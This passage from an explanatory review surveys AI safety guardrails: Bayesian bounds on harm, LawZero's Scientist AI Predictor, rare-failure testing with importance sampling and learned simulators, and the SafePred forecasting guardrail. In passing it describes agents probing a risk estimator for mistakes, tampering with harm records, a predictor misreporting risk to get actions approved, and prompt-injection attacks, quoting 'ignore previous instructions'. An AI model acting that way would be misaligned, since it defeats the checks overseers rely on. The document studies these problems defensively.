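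Setting the threshold also requires real examples of danger. If the filter may miss at most a share δ of dangerous actions, the method of Mootz and colleagues needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded dangers for calibration, which is 49 when δ is 2 per cent. The warehouse robot would need about 98,000 short trips to record that many falls.

### Checking before acting

An uncertain agent can sometimes find out more before it decides. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes but cannot see the blind spot. A world model might simulate several lane changes that all turn out safe because none of its samples happened to include another car. The driver would do better to recognise that they don't know what is in the blind spot, and look.

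Their system keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities for what the current situation might be, and updates it after each observation. The language model can consult this belief before it acts. For example, if an object is equally likely to be in any of five cupboards, each has a probability of 20 per cent. After the agent finds the first one empty, the probability for each of the other four rises to 25 per cent.

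Suppose again that the floor by the dock is wet on one trip in 100 and that the short route is dangerous only then, with an expected loss of 25. If the robot always takes the short route, its average value per trip is 10 − 0.01 × 25 = 9.75. If it checks the floor first and takes the long route when it is wet, the average is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 8 = 9.98. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the check itself reduces the average by less than 0.23. If the floor were wet on 8 per cent of trips, the two routes would be equally good without a check, and a check would be worth up to 1.84 per trip.

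Kumar and colleagues tested their system with three language models in three text-based games, where agents had to find objects or carry out simple experiments. Access to both beliefs and simulation helped in every case, although the gains were small when the language model could already complete nearly all the tasks. Beliefs helped more than a record of past observations alone. In one game, an agent had to heat an egg that was hidden in a rubbish bin. Without the belief, it ran out of steps while searching places where the game never puts eggs, but when it had the belief, it asked for a list of possible places and eventually found the egg.

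These tests measured task success, not safety, and the researchers built the beliefs by hand from each game's rules. A real agent would have to learn its beliefs and would need a safe way to check them. It would also have to know what to check. If the warehouse robot's belief covers shelves and workers but not moisture, it has no reason to inspect the floor.

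## Can the probability of harm be bounded when the true dynamics are unknown?

An agent that can't learn more before acting can still be careful by considering several theories of how the world works and assuming the worst one that remains plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to derive bounds on the risk of an action. Unlike a probabilistic shield, the method doesn't need the true transition probabilities, but the true theory must be among those the agent considers.

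Bengio and colleagues compare the agent's theories to a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can overrule the member who correctly expects harm. If it always follows the member who expects the most harm, it never underestimates the risk, but one member with a far-fetched theory can stop it from doing anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit the choice of whom to follow to members whose theories the evidence still supports.

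### Three theories about a wet floor

Each theory starts with a prior weight, which is its probability before any evidence. After the agent sees data D, Bayes' rule gives theory τ a new weight, called the posterior:

**P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)**

A theory gains weight if it made the observed data likely. The new weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to cross a wet patch and may do so only if the risk of dropping its load is at most 5 per cent. It starts with three theories, all given equal weight, and a human driver has already taken it across five times without a drop.

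| Theory | Risk per crossing | Chance of five safe crossings | Weight after five safe crossings | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water has no effect | 0.01% | 99.95% | 49.3% | 0.005% |
| The floor is slightly slippery | 1% | 95.1% | 46.9% | 0.47% |
| A coating turns slick when wet | 40% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 1.53% |

The last column adds up to an average risk of 2.0 per cent, so a robot that uses the average will cross. The risk is 40 per cent under the slick-coating theory, which five safe crossings are too few to rule out. A robot that acts on that theory will not cross.

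### The bound for independent data

The simpler bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Let H be harm, x the situation and proposed action, and τ* the true theory. The cautious theory, τ̃, is the one with the largest product of weight and predicted risk, which in the table is the slick coating. Once the agent has enough data:

**P(H | x, τ\*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D)**

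With enough data, the true theory ends up with the highest weight. The cautious theory's weight multiplied by its predicted risk is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the cautious theory has no more weight, its predicted risk must be at least as high.

The proof shows that some amount of data is enough, but not how much. If the coating is slick, there is a 1.7 per cent chance that the first eight crossings are all safe. The slightly-slippery theory would then have the largest product, and the robot would estimate the risk at 1 per cent when it is actually 40 per cent.

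### The bound for dependent data

An agent's choices affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. Bengio and colleagues give a bound for this case that holds from the start, except with a small probability δ that the designer chooses.

The first step of the argument is to limit how badly luck can mislead the agent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. The inverse of that weight is like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a stock has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, because otherwise buying it and selling at that price would be profitable on average.

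The agent then ranks its theories by weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If K is the set of theories it keeps, then:

**P(H | x, τ\*, D) ≤ max over τ in K of P(H | x, τ, D), provided α < δ × P(τ\*)**

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step and for every action the agent considers. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the agent more cautious.

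In the wet-floor example, each theory has a prior weight of 1/3. For a δ of 5 per cent, α must be below 0.0167, so suppose the designer picks 0.01. After five safe crossings, the slick-coating theory has a weight of 3.8 per cent and stays in the set, so the robot is not allowed to cross. After eight, its weight is 0.9 per cent and it drops out. The highest risk under the remaining theories is 1 per cent, so the robot is allowed to cross. This would be a mistake if the coating were slick, but the chance of eight safe crossings on a slick coating is 1.7 per cent, within the 5 per cent that δ allows. With an α of 0.05, the robot would have been allowed to cross after five safe crossings, but the guarantee would not apply.

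The lower the prior weight of the true theory, the smaller α must be for the guarantee to hold. If that weight is one in a million and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below one in 20 million. The agent then has to keep many far-fetched theories, and for almost any action one of them may predict disaster. The designer also has to guess how small α should be, because nobody knows which theory is true.

### The exploding bandit

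Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. There are 10 arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. The agent can't see which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each actual reward varies randomly around that average.

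The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward of the best arm in a typical game. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory with the same prior weight. The agent updates the weights after every reward and tends to choose the arms it expects to give the highest reward. A guardrail removes any arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a limit. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

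| Guardrail | Risk estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true theory's | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average | Weighted average of all theories | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Independent-data bound | That of the theory with the largest weight × risk | Very cautious, though its assumptions don't hold here |
| Dependent-data bound, α near 0 | Highest among many theories | Rejects almost every arm, with few deaths and little reward |
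| Dependent-data bound, α near 1 | Highest among very few theories | Rejects few arms, with frequent deaths |

With α near 1, the agent earned more reward by taking more risks, but at a limit of 0.1, early explosions became common enough to reduce the reward again. With α in the middle of the range, the guardrail did about as well as the plain average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

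The cheating guardrail uses the exact risk of every arm and still allows many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because the permitted risks add up over repeated actions, as they do with a shield that checks one action at a time. If every action carries a risk of exactly 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent. The Bayesian bound doesn't prevent the risks from adding up, because it applies to the risk of each action separately.

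The researchers also measured how often the dependent-data estimate was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that chose arms at random. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, a large α usually produced an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from the safer arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

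The conditions were favourable because the true theory was always on the list and a computer could update all 1,024 weights exactly. Even so, a guarantee with δ at 5 per cent requires α below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. The experiment gives little reason to expect a setting that is both provably safe and useful.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

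The 2024 bounds don't specify what kind of system should estimate the risk. A capable system with its own goals might report a low risk to get an action approved. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, wants to prevent this with a design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind the design's central part, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

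The training data separate facts from claims. Measurements and mathematical proofs enter as facts. Most other text enters as a record that someone said something, such as "Company X stated that its product is safe". The Predictor then estimates whether the product is safe. This separation is meant to let the Predictor explain what people write without learning to imitate their goals.

The training process also ignores the effects of the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who wants to forecast a World Cup match correctly and can do so by predicting a loss and then playing badly. To remove this incentive, the developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it answers. They also can't choose between two versions by comparing their effects in use. The Predictor can still forecast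 the consequences of an answer when someone asks it to.

Separate code, which people can inspect, handles planning and action. Before it releases an answer, it asks the Predictor for two probabilities of a harm that the designers have named: p₁ if it releases the answer and p₀ if it withholds it. The guardrail compares them as log-odds:

**excess = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))**

If the excess reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing the first estimate would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, the excess would be about 3.7.

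Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to rare harms. An answer that raises a risk from one in a million to one in 10,000 has an excess of 4.6. One that raises a risk from 50 to 60 per cent has an excess of only 0.4, although it adds far more expected harm. The rule also assumes that withholding the answer is the safe choice, which isn't always true when an agent is in the middle of a task.

This guardrail uses the Predictor's overall probability, which averages over theories, whereas the 2024 method uses the worst plausible theory. On the wet floor, the guardrail would start from the 2 per cent average. That might still be enough to block the crossing, because if waiting carried a 0.01 per cent risk, the excess would be 5.3.

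### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the log-odds of the named harm above an acceptable level even with the guardrail in place:

**chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R**

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

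Nobody can calculate either number directly for a real system, so the case depends on arguments that both are small. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, to damage the mental health of 100 chatbot users, a Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The researchers offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a neural network, the errors could easily have a common cause, since one learned error about what harms people could affect all 10,000 judgements. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing the harm.

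The claim also excludes harm from mistakes caused by missing data or too little computing power. The theorem measures danger against the ideal Bayesian posterior for the available data, and that posterior can be wrong about the world. If a robot's log contains no falls, even an honest Predictor may underestimate the risk of one, and a single underestimate is enough to send the robot past the dock. The theorem therefore addresses deception by the Predictor but doesn't solve the problem of rare catastrophes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges this limit and adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built around the Predictor.

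### Objections and replies

Both papers require the true theory to have some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two symmetrical theories, such as that heads comes up 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent. With these figures, each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the theories by 9, so the agent swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

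They reply that, with independent data, the weight still settles on whichever theories are closest to the truth. This helps with ordinary predictions, but a theory can be close to the truth on average and still miss a fall that happens once in 2,000 trips. The 2026 paper allows any theory that people can express in language, mathematics or code, and gives shorter ones more prior weight. This makes the true theory much more likely to be included, but its prior weight is also likely to be tiny. If a theory takes 100 bits to write down and each bit halves its weight, it starts at about 10^−30, and the 2024 bound would need an even smaller α.

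The weights are also hard to compute, because no computer can go through every theory of the real world. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior, so that most of the computation happens before the agent has to act. They concede that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. An ensemble is a rough substitute, but its members can all miss the same danger. In the 2026 paper, the researchers say their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Until then, they recommend using safety margins and withholding answers.

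Someone also has to define harm. Both papers let designers describe it in ordinary language and have the system consider several interpretations, so that a worrying one still counts. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail, and the Predictor isn't trained to pursue or avoid anything. This offers limited reassurance in the robot's case, because the guardrail is what keeps the robot away from the dock.

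An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the record is first wrong. With a small enough α, the 2024 method keeps both theories. If tampering counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

The hardest objection is that an agent may learn to find actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong, as the Road Runner agent did with its blocker. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. Scientist AI removes one version of it, in which the estimator has a goal that favors the action going ahead, but the agent proposing the action can still search for the estimator's mistakes. The 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover adversarial questions. The paper says the training data should give some protection, because it presents "ignore previous instructions"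 only as a record that someone wrote those words.

In *AI SAFETY*, Lu and Bengio (2026) recommend combining the Predictor with independent controls. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new vulnerability. Other software would check the agent's permissions and the target's identity, and could send the decision to a person. The agent would have to get past several checks with different weaknesses.

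### From theory to a working guardrail

The 2026 paper reports no experiments but describes some that could disprove its assumptions. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

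None of the papers on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 reported a test of a trained Predictor or its guardrail. Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?*, published that month, describes a system still under construction. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Other researchers have tested simpler, non-Bayesian guardrails of this kind on language-model agents. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety.

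## How can rare failures be found before deployment?

Whatever shield, planner or guardrail an agent uses, its developers need to know how often the whole system fails. They can run it many times and count the failures, but they need more runs when failures are rarer.

### The cost of plain testing

In Monte Carlo testing, engineers draw test conditions at random, as often as they would occur in real use. If the true failure rate is p, the typical error of the estimate after n runs, as a share of p, is:

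**relative error = √[(1 − p) ÷ (p × n)]**

Suppose engineers improve the warehouse robot until it falls only once in 100,000 trips. Ten million test trips, which would take 19 years at a minute each, would produce about 100 falls. That count typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100, so the estimated fall rate would be off by more than 10 per cent about one time in three. Reducing that to one time in 20 would take about 38 million trips.

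Showing only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes fewer trips. By the rule of three, about 300,000 without a fall are enough. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the company relied on plain testing, it would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident the car is worth deploying.

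### Making failures more common in the test

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting for the change. Each failure counts with a weight:

**weight = real probability of the test conditions ÷ their probability in the test**

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

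Suppose the improved robot falls only when the floor is wet and the load is heavy. These conditions occur together on one trip in 1,000, and the robot then falls one time in 100. If every test uses a wet floor and a heavy load, falls become 1,000 times more common, so each one is given a weight of 1/1,000. In 10,000 tests, the engineers see about 100 falls. The estimated fall rate is 100 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, with an error of 10 per cent. Plain testing would need 10 million trips to reach the same error.

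This is the ideal case. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a variance formula from which the number of runs for a 10 per cent error follows:

**runs = 100 × (1 − r + D) ÷ r**

Here r is the failure rate in the test, and D measures how unevenly the test raises the chances of different failures. When r is 1 in 100, the formula gives 9,900 runs if D is 0 and 19,900 if D is 1.

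The method underestimates the failure rate if the test leaves out a type of failure. Suppose the robot also has a faulty sensor that makes it fall on 1 in 100,000 other trips, so its true failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. The table shows what 10,000 tests would produce.

| Share of tests with a wet floor and heavy load | Likely estimate |
|---|---|
| All | About 1 in 100,000, half the true rate |
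| 99 per cent | Also about 1 in 100,000, but with a 0.1 per cent chance of about 1 in 100 |
| Half | Also about 1 in 100,000, but with a 5 per cent chance of about 1 in 4,800 |

In the top row, more tests would never correct the estimate. In the other two rows, the estimate is right on average, but only because rare, enormous overestimates balance many underestimates. With half the tests on other trips, reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 5 million runs, as many as plain testing. The engineers can't reduce the number of runs until they learn which conditions trigger the sensor fault.

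Yang and colleagues apply importance sampling to language models. These models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so they may do something harmful once in millions of attempts at the same task. The researchers adjust a copy of the model until it produces the rare event more often, then weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. They tested this method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. When the event was the presence of particular tokens and its probability was below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling.

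The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from an altered GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95 per cent of estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. An output's weight is a product over all its tokens, so long outputs make the weights unstable. If a failure is 100 tokens long and the altered model makes each token 10 per cent less likely, the failure has a weight of about 38,000. Yang and colleagues warn that a batch of samples can look stable because the failures that the altered model makes less likely never appear in it.

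### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

To choose test conditions, engineers need to know where failures are likely, but a good agent fails too rarely for them to learn this from its failures. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues solved this by using failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed far more often. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure of the final agent, the system drew a batch of random starting conditions, tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

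The researchers tested the method on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The search results are medians for five agents. The estimates of the failure rate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time.

| Runs needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
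| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor cut the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. It cut the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34, because an estimate has to cover every type of failure, while a search can stop at the first. For estimates, the system therefore favoured risky starting conditions less strongly, in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk. If two starting conditions were otherwise equally likely, one with 100 times the predicted risk of the other was ten times as likely to be chosen for a test.

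Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs, more than the agent's whole training, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the humanoid fail even once. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed under random testing, so they could not use the results to rank those 36. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

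The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. The predictor only has to rank the starting conditions correctly, not estimate how much safer the final agent is. But if early versions of the warehouse robot fell because they took corners too fast, and the final version slows down for corners but slips on wet patches, the predictor would send most tests to sharp corners. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which requires at most twice as many tests as random testing alone. The random tests would still find the new type of failure no faster than before.

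A search for failures can also learn from near misses, without any weaker agents. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collision in 2,000 runs.

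An adversary trained by reinforcement learning, and penalised less the closer the vehicles came to each other, caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. A generative model trained repeatedly on the most dangerous errors found so far caused collisions in 3.1 per cent. Both methods chose errors in order to cause a crash, so neither figure is the truck's own failure rate.

The generative model produced fewer collisions than the adversary but was in some ways more informative. It found more varied and more probable errors, while the adversary tended to repeat one pattern. In four of the generative model's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They assumed an upper limit on sensor error instead of measuring a real sensor, and did not check the failures on a real truck.

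### Testing inside a learned simulator

Conventional simulators calculate motion from physical equations, so engineers have to model every object, which is hard for liquids and soft materials. A learned simulator is a world model used as a test environment. It generates camera images, the policy responds to them, and the model generates the images that would follow.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapted the video model Veo 2 to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. The researchers compared eight versions of a robot policy in the simulator and in more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

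The researchers also used an image editor to add new objects and backgrounds to the starting scene. The simulator correctly predicted that success would fall most with an unfamiliar object to pick up, less with a new background, and least with extra objects on the table.

The same editing can create dangerous scenes without endangering anyone. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand beside the block. When told to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it, the robot closed it anyway. The researchers recreated both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. These tests confirm that the simulator can find real hazards, but they don't measure how often those hazards would occur.

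It also has technical limits. Each test lasted only eight seconds, contact with small objects was often unrealistic, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere.

Waymo (2026) has a similar simulator for its driverless cars, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's simulator can therefore generate events that its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It produces both camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can describe a scene in words, place other road users in it or convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. They can also replay a recorded drive with different actions. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely simulated failures match real ones.

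### How closely do simulated failures match real ones?

Several learned simulators predict average success well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between simulated and real success rates for six robot policies, with 90 sessions per policy. However, the simulator received each policy's actions in advance, so the policies did not respond to its images. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 for three policies on four tasks, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 and a broadly realistic mix of failure types.

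A simulator's failure rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the true ones. If it halved every policy's failure rate, the correlation would still be perfect. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a policy that succeeds 40 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but not to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 per cent, which is about 7,000 times smaller than the error. The earlier simulators it was compared with also tended to show failed grasps as successes, most clearly when the true success rate was low.

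In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how policies fail as well as how often. They compared seven world models with a conventional simulator, counting planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, separately from execution failures, such as dropping an object. The models' frequencies for these failure types differed from the simulator's by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points when the researchers reran the simulator itself. When they tested six of the models against a real humanoid robot, the average error was 9 to 24 points.

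The models were also poor at detecting where a small change turns success into failure. In one task, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Across 60 pairs of scenes with small differences like this, the models understated the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons. A developer who relied on them would conclude that the policies were much less sensitive to their surroundings than they were.

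Scoring simulated videos can add further errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes cases where an automated judge reported success or near-success although almost nothing in the scene had changed.

### Hazards that the simulator leaves out

A learned simulator cannot reveal a hazard that it does not represent. If engineers train it on a log without falls, the warehouse robot may drive along the dock edge a million times in simulation without falling. Importance sampling does not help when falls have zero probability in every simulated condition, because testing a condition more often does not change that probability.

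If the robot also plans with a world model trained on the same log, the test repeats the robot's mistake. Wang and colleagues conclude that a simulator's value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system under test and how many relevant conditions it covers.

One way to find rare failures is to use an independent physics simulator. It calculates the effect of gravity, so a simulated robot that drives off an edge will fall even if no log contains a fall. The simulator's assumptions, such as the friction of the floor, are also explicit enough to check. However, someone still has to include hazards such as a wet patch and give the patch realistic friction.

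Real trials can correct the average result from an imperfect simulator. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run some tests both in reality and in a physics simulator. They then add the average difference (real minus simulated) to the result of many more simulated tests. Suppose a robot succeeds in 92 per cent of 1,000 simulated tests. In 50 tests run both ways, it succeeds 88 per cent of the time in simulation and 80 per cent in reality. The corrected estimate is 92 − 8 = 84 per cent.

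In the experiments, this reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent, but not when the simulator was too inaccurate. The method helps little with rare failures, because 50 real trials would almost certainly not include a one-in-100,000 fall.

Hand-built scenarios can include hazards that don't appear in any log, such as those in the scenes with the hand and the scissors. But they cover only the hazards their designers think of, and they don't give a failure rate by themselves. To estimate one, engineers would also have to know how often each situation occurs, such as a robot being asked to grab a block beside someone's hand.

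Real incidents can reveal hazards that tests missed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed but still drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo began restricting its cars' operation that day through weather controls and map changes, and decided on a recall four days later, according to a recall report from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles.

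Two months earlier, Waymo's announcement of its world model had included a simulated flood in a suburban cul-de-sac, but the recall concerned faster roads. A simulated flood can reveal this kind of failure only if the test also uses the right road and speed.

Engineers can also use failures to correct the simulator. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot actions, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object early. They then ran the altered actions to see which failed, and retrained existing world models on the results. In one set of simulated tasks, a model predicted success for 80 per cent of the failed actions before retraining. Four retrained models did so for 38 per cent on average.

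In one of those models, the share of successful actions wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31 to 38 per cent. The same model could still barely distinguish success from failure on another set of tasks. When Xu and colleagues left individual types of altered action out of the training, the improvement carried over unevenly to the omitted types.

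## Do language-model agents act more safely when they forecast consequences first?

A language model learns from text that describes many actions and their results, so it can often predict what a click or a command will do. This makes lookahead possible for agents that edit files, browse websites and run software, even though nobody has written down the states and transition probabilities that a shield would need in these settings.

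### How a language model predicts the next state

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "text world model" for a world model that gives its predictions as text, such as a web page, the output of a command or a user's reply. Developers mainly build these models by prompting an existing language model, training one further on recorded transitions, or having one write a program that simulates the environment and then running that program.

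The model can predict the whole next state or only what changes. Predicting the whole state suits small text games, where Li and colleagues cite a study with about 99 per cent accuracy for single steps. A web page can be thousands of tokens long, but a click changes only a few elements, so web agents often predict only the change. This takes less work, but in tests of WebDreamer, short descriptions of changes lost their usefulness faster than other formats as the agent planned more steps ahead.

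A model that predicts single steps accurately may still plan a whole task badly. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on websites and desktop programs. Given a screen and an action, the models picked the true next screen from two options 77 to 86 per cent of the time. When they planned a whole task, another language model judged that their plans matched the documented procedure in only 50 to 65 per cent of cases. With relevant tutorials in the prompt, the match rose to between 85 and 95 per cent. The models seem to have lacked facts about particular programs more than the ability to plan. Newer models probably do better, but they still need outside information about software that has changed since their training.

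### From a written rule to a revised plan

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a text world model as a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. In the paper's example, an agent has to set up a software project that needs a different version of Python. The instructions don't mention a virtual environment, which would keep the new version separate from the rest of the computer, so the agent tries to change the computer's base version.

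The project would then run, so a guardrail that checked only the current screen and action would probably allow the change. But package managers and important system services depend on the base version, and repairing them could require reinstalling the operating system.

The guardrail, SafePred, works in five steps.

1. A language model extracts rules from written safety documents and merges duplicates. It also adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal.
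2. The agent proposes an action. The world model receives the action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan, up to seven earlier steps and a text description of the screen.
3. The world model writes two forecasts. The short-term forecast describes what will change on the screen. The long-term forecast describes whether the action will advance the task, block it, cause something irreversible or lead away from the goal.
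4. The world model lists the rules that the action would break and explains why. SafePred turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within a set limit, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the world model suggests a safer approach, and the agent revises its action and its overall plan. The cycle can repeat up to a set number of times.

For the Python change, a useful long-term forecast would include the services that depend on the base version, and the advice would be to create a virtual environment.

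SafePred's long-term forecast is a single judgement about where an action leads. Chen and colleagues avoid simulating a chain of future screens because the predictions drift and an attacker could change the environment at any point. The drawback is that there are no intermediate predictions to check. Chen and colleagues also found that SafePred worked less well when the rules were vague, even though its forecasts could still be accurate.

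### What the tests of SafePred measured

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. OS-Harm has desktop tasks, some with attacks and some in which the agent may cause harm on its own. WASP tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and SafePred ran on Qwen3-Max. HarmonyGuard, which also ran on Qwen3-Max, checks actions and gives feedback but does not forecast.

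| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These results provide little evidence about delayed harm, which was the reason for forecasting. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text or writing insecure code. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. HarmonyGuard did no better than the agent alone, so SafePred's advantage on long-term risks comes from three tasks. Chen and colleagues give a completion rate of 35 per cent for these tasks, but that is the rate for OS-Harm as a whole. Their other figures imply 25 per cent, compared with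 22.7 per cent without a guardrail.

Some of the improvement probably came from SafePred's advice rather than from better detection of unsafe actions. When Chen and colleagues had each system label recorded WASP actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6 per cent of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5 per cent. When SafePred gave no advice on individual steps, the agent still followed the rules on every long-term task but completed only 15.9 per cent of them.

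In one case, an agent was about to type a made-up password at an administrator prompt. SafePred's advice led it to stop and wait for the user. If a guardrail had only blocked the action, the agent might have kept trying it.

SafePred raised the average number of tokens per task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled the running time. HarmonyGuard took just as long as SafePred but used about 159,000 tokens per task.

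### A faster forecast of accumulating risk

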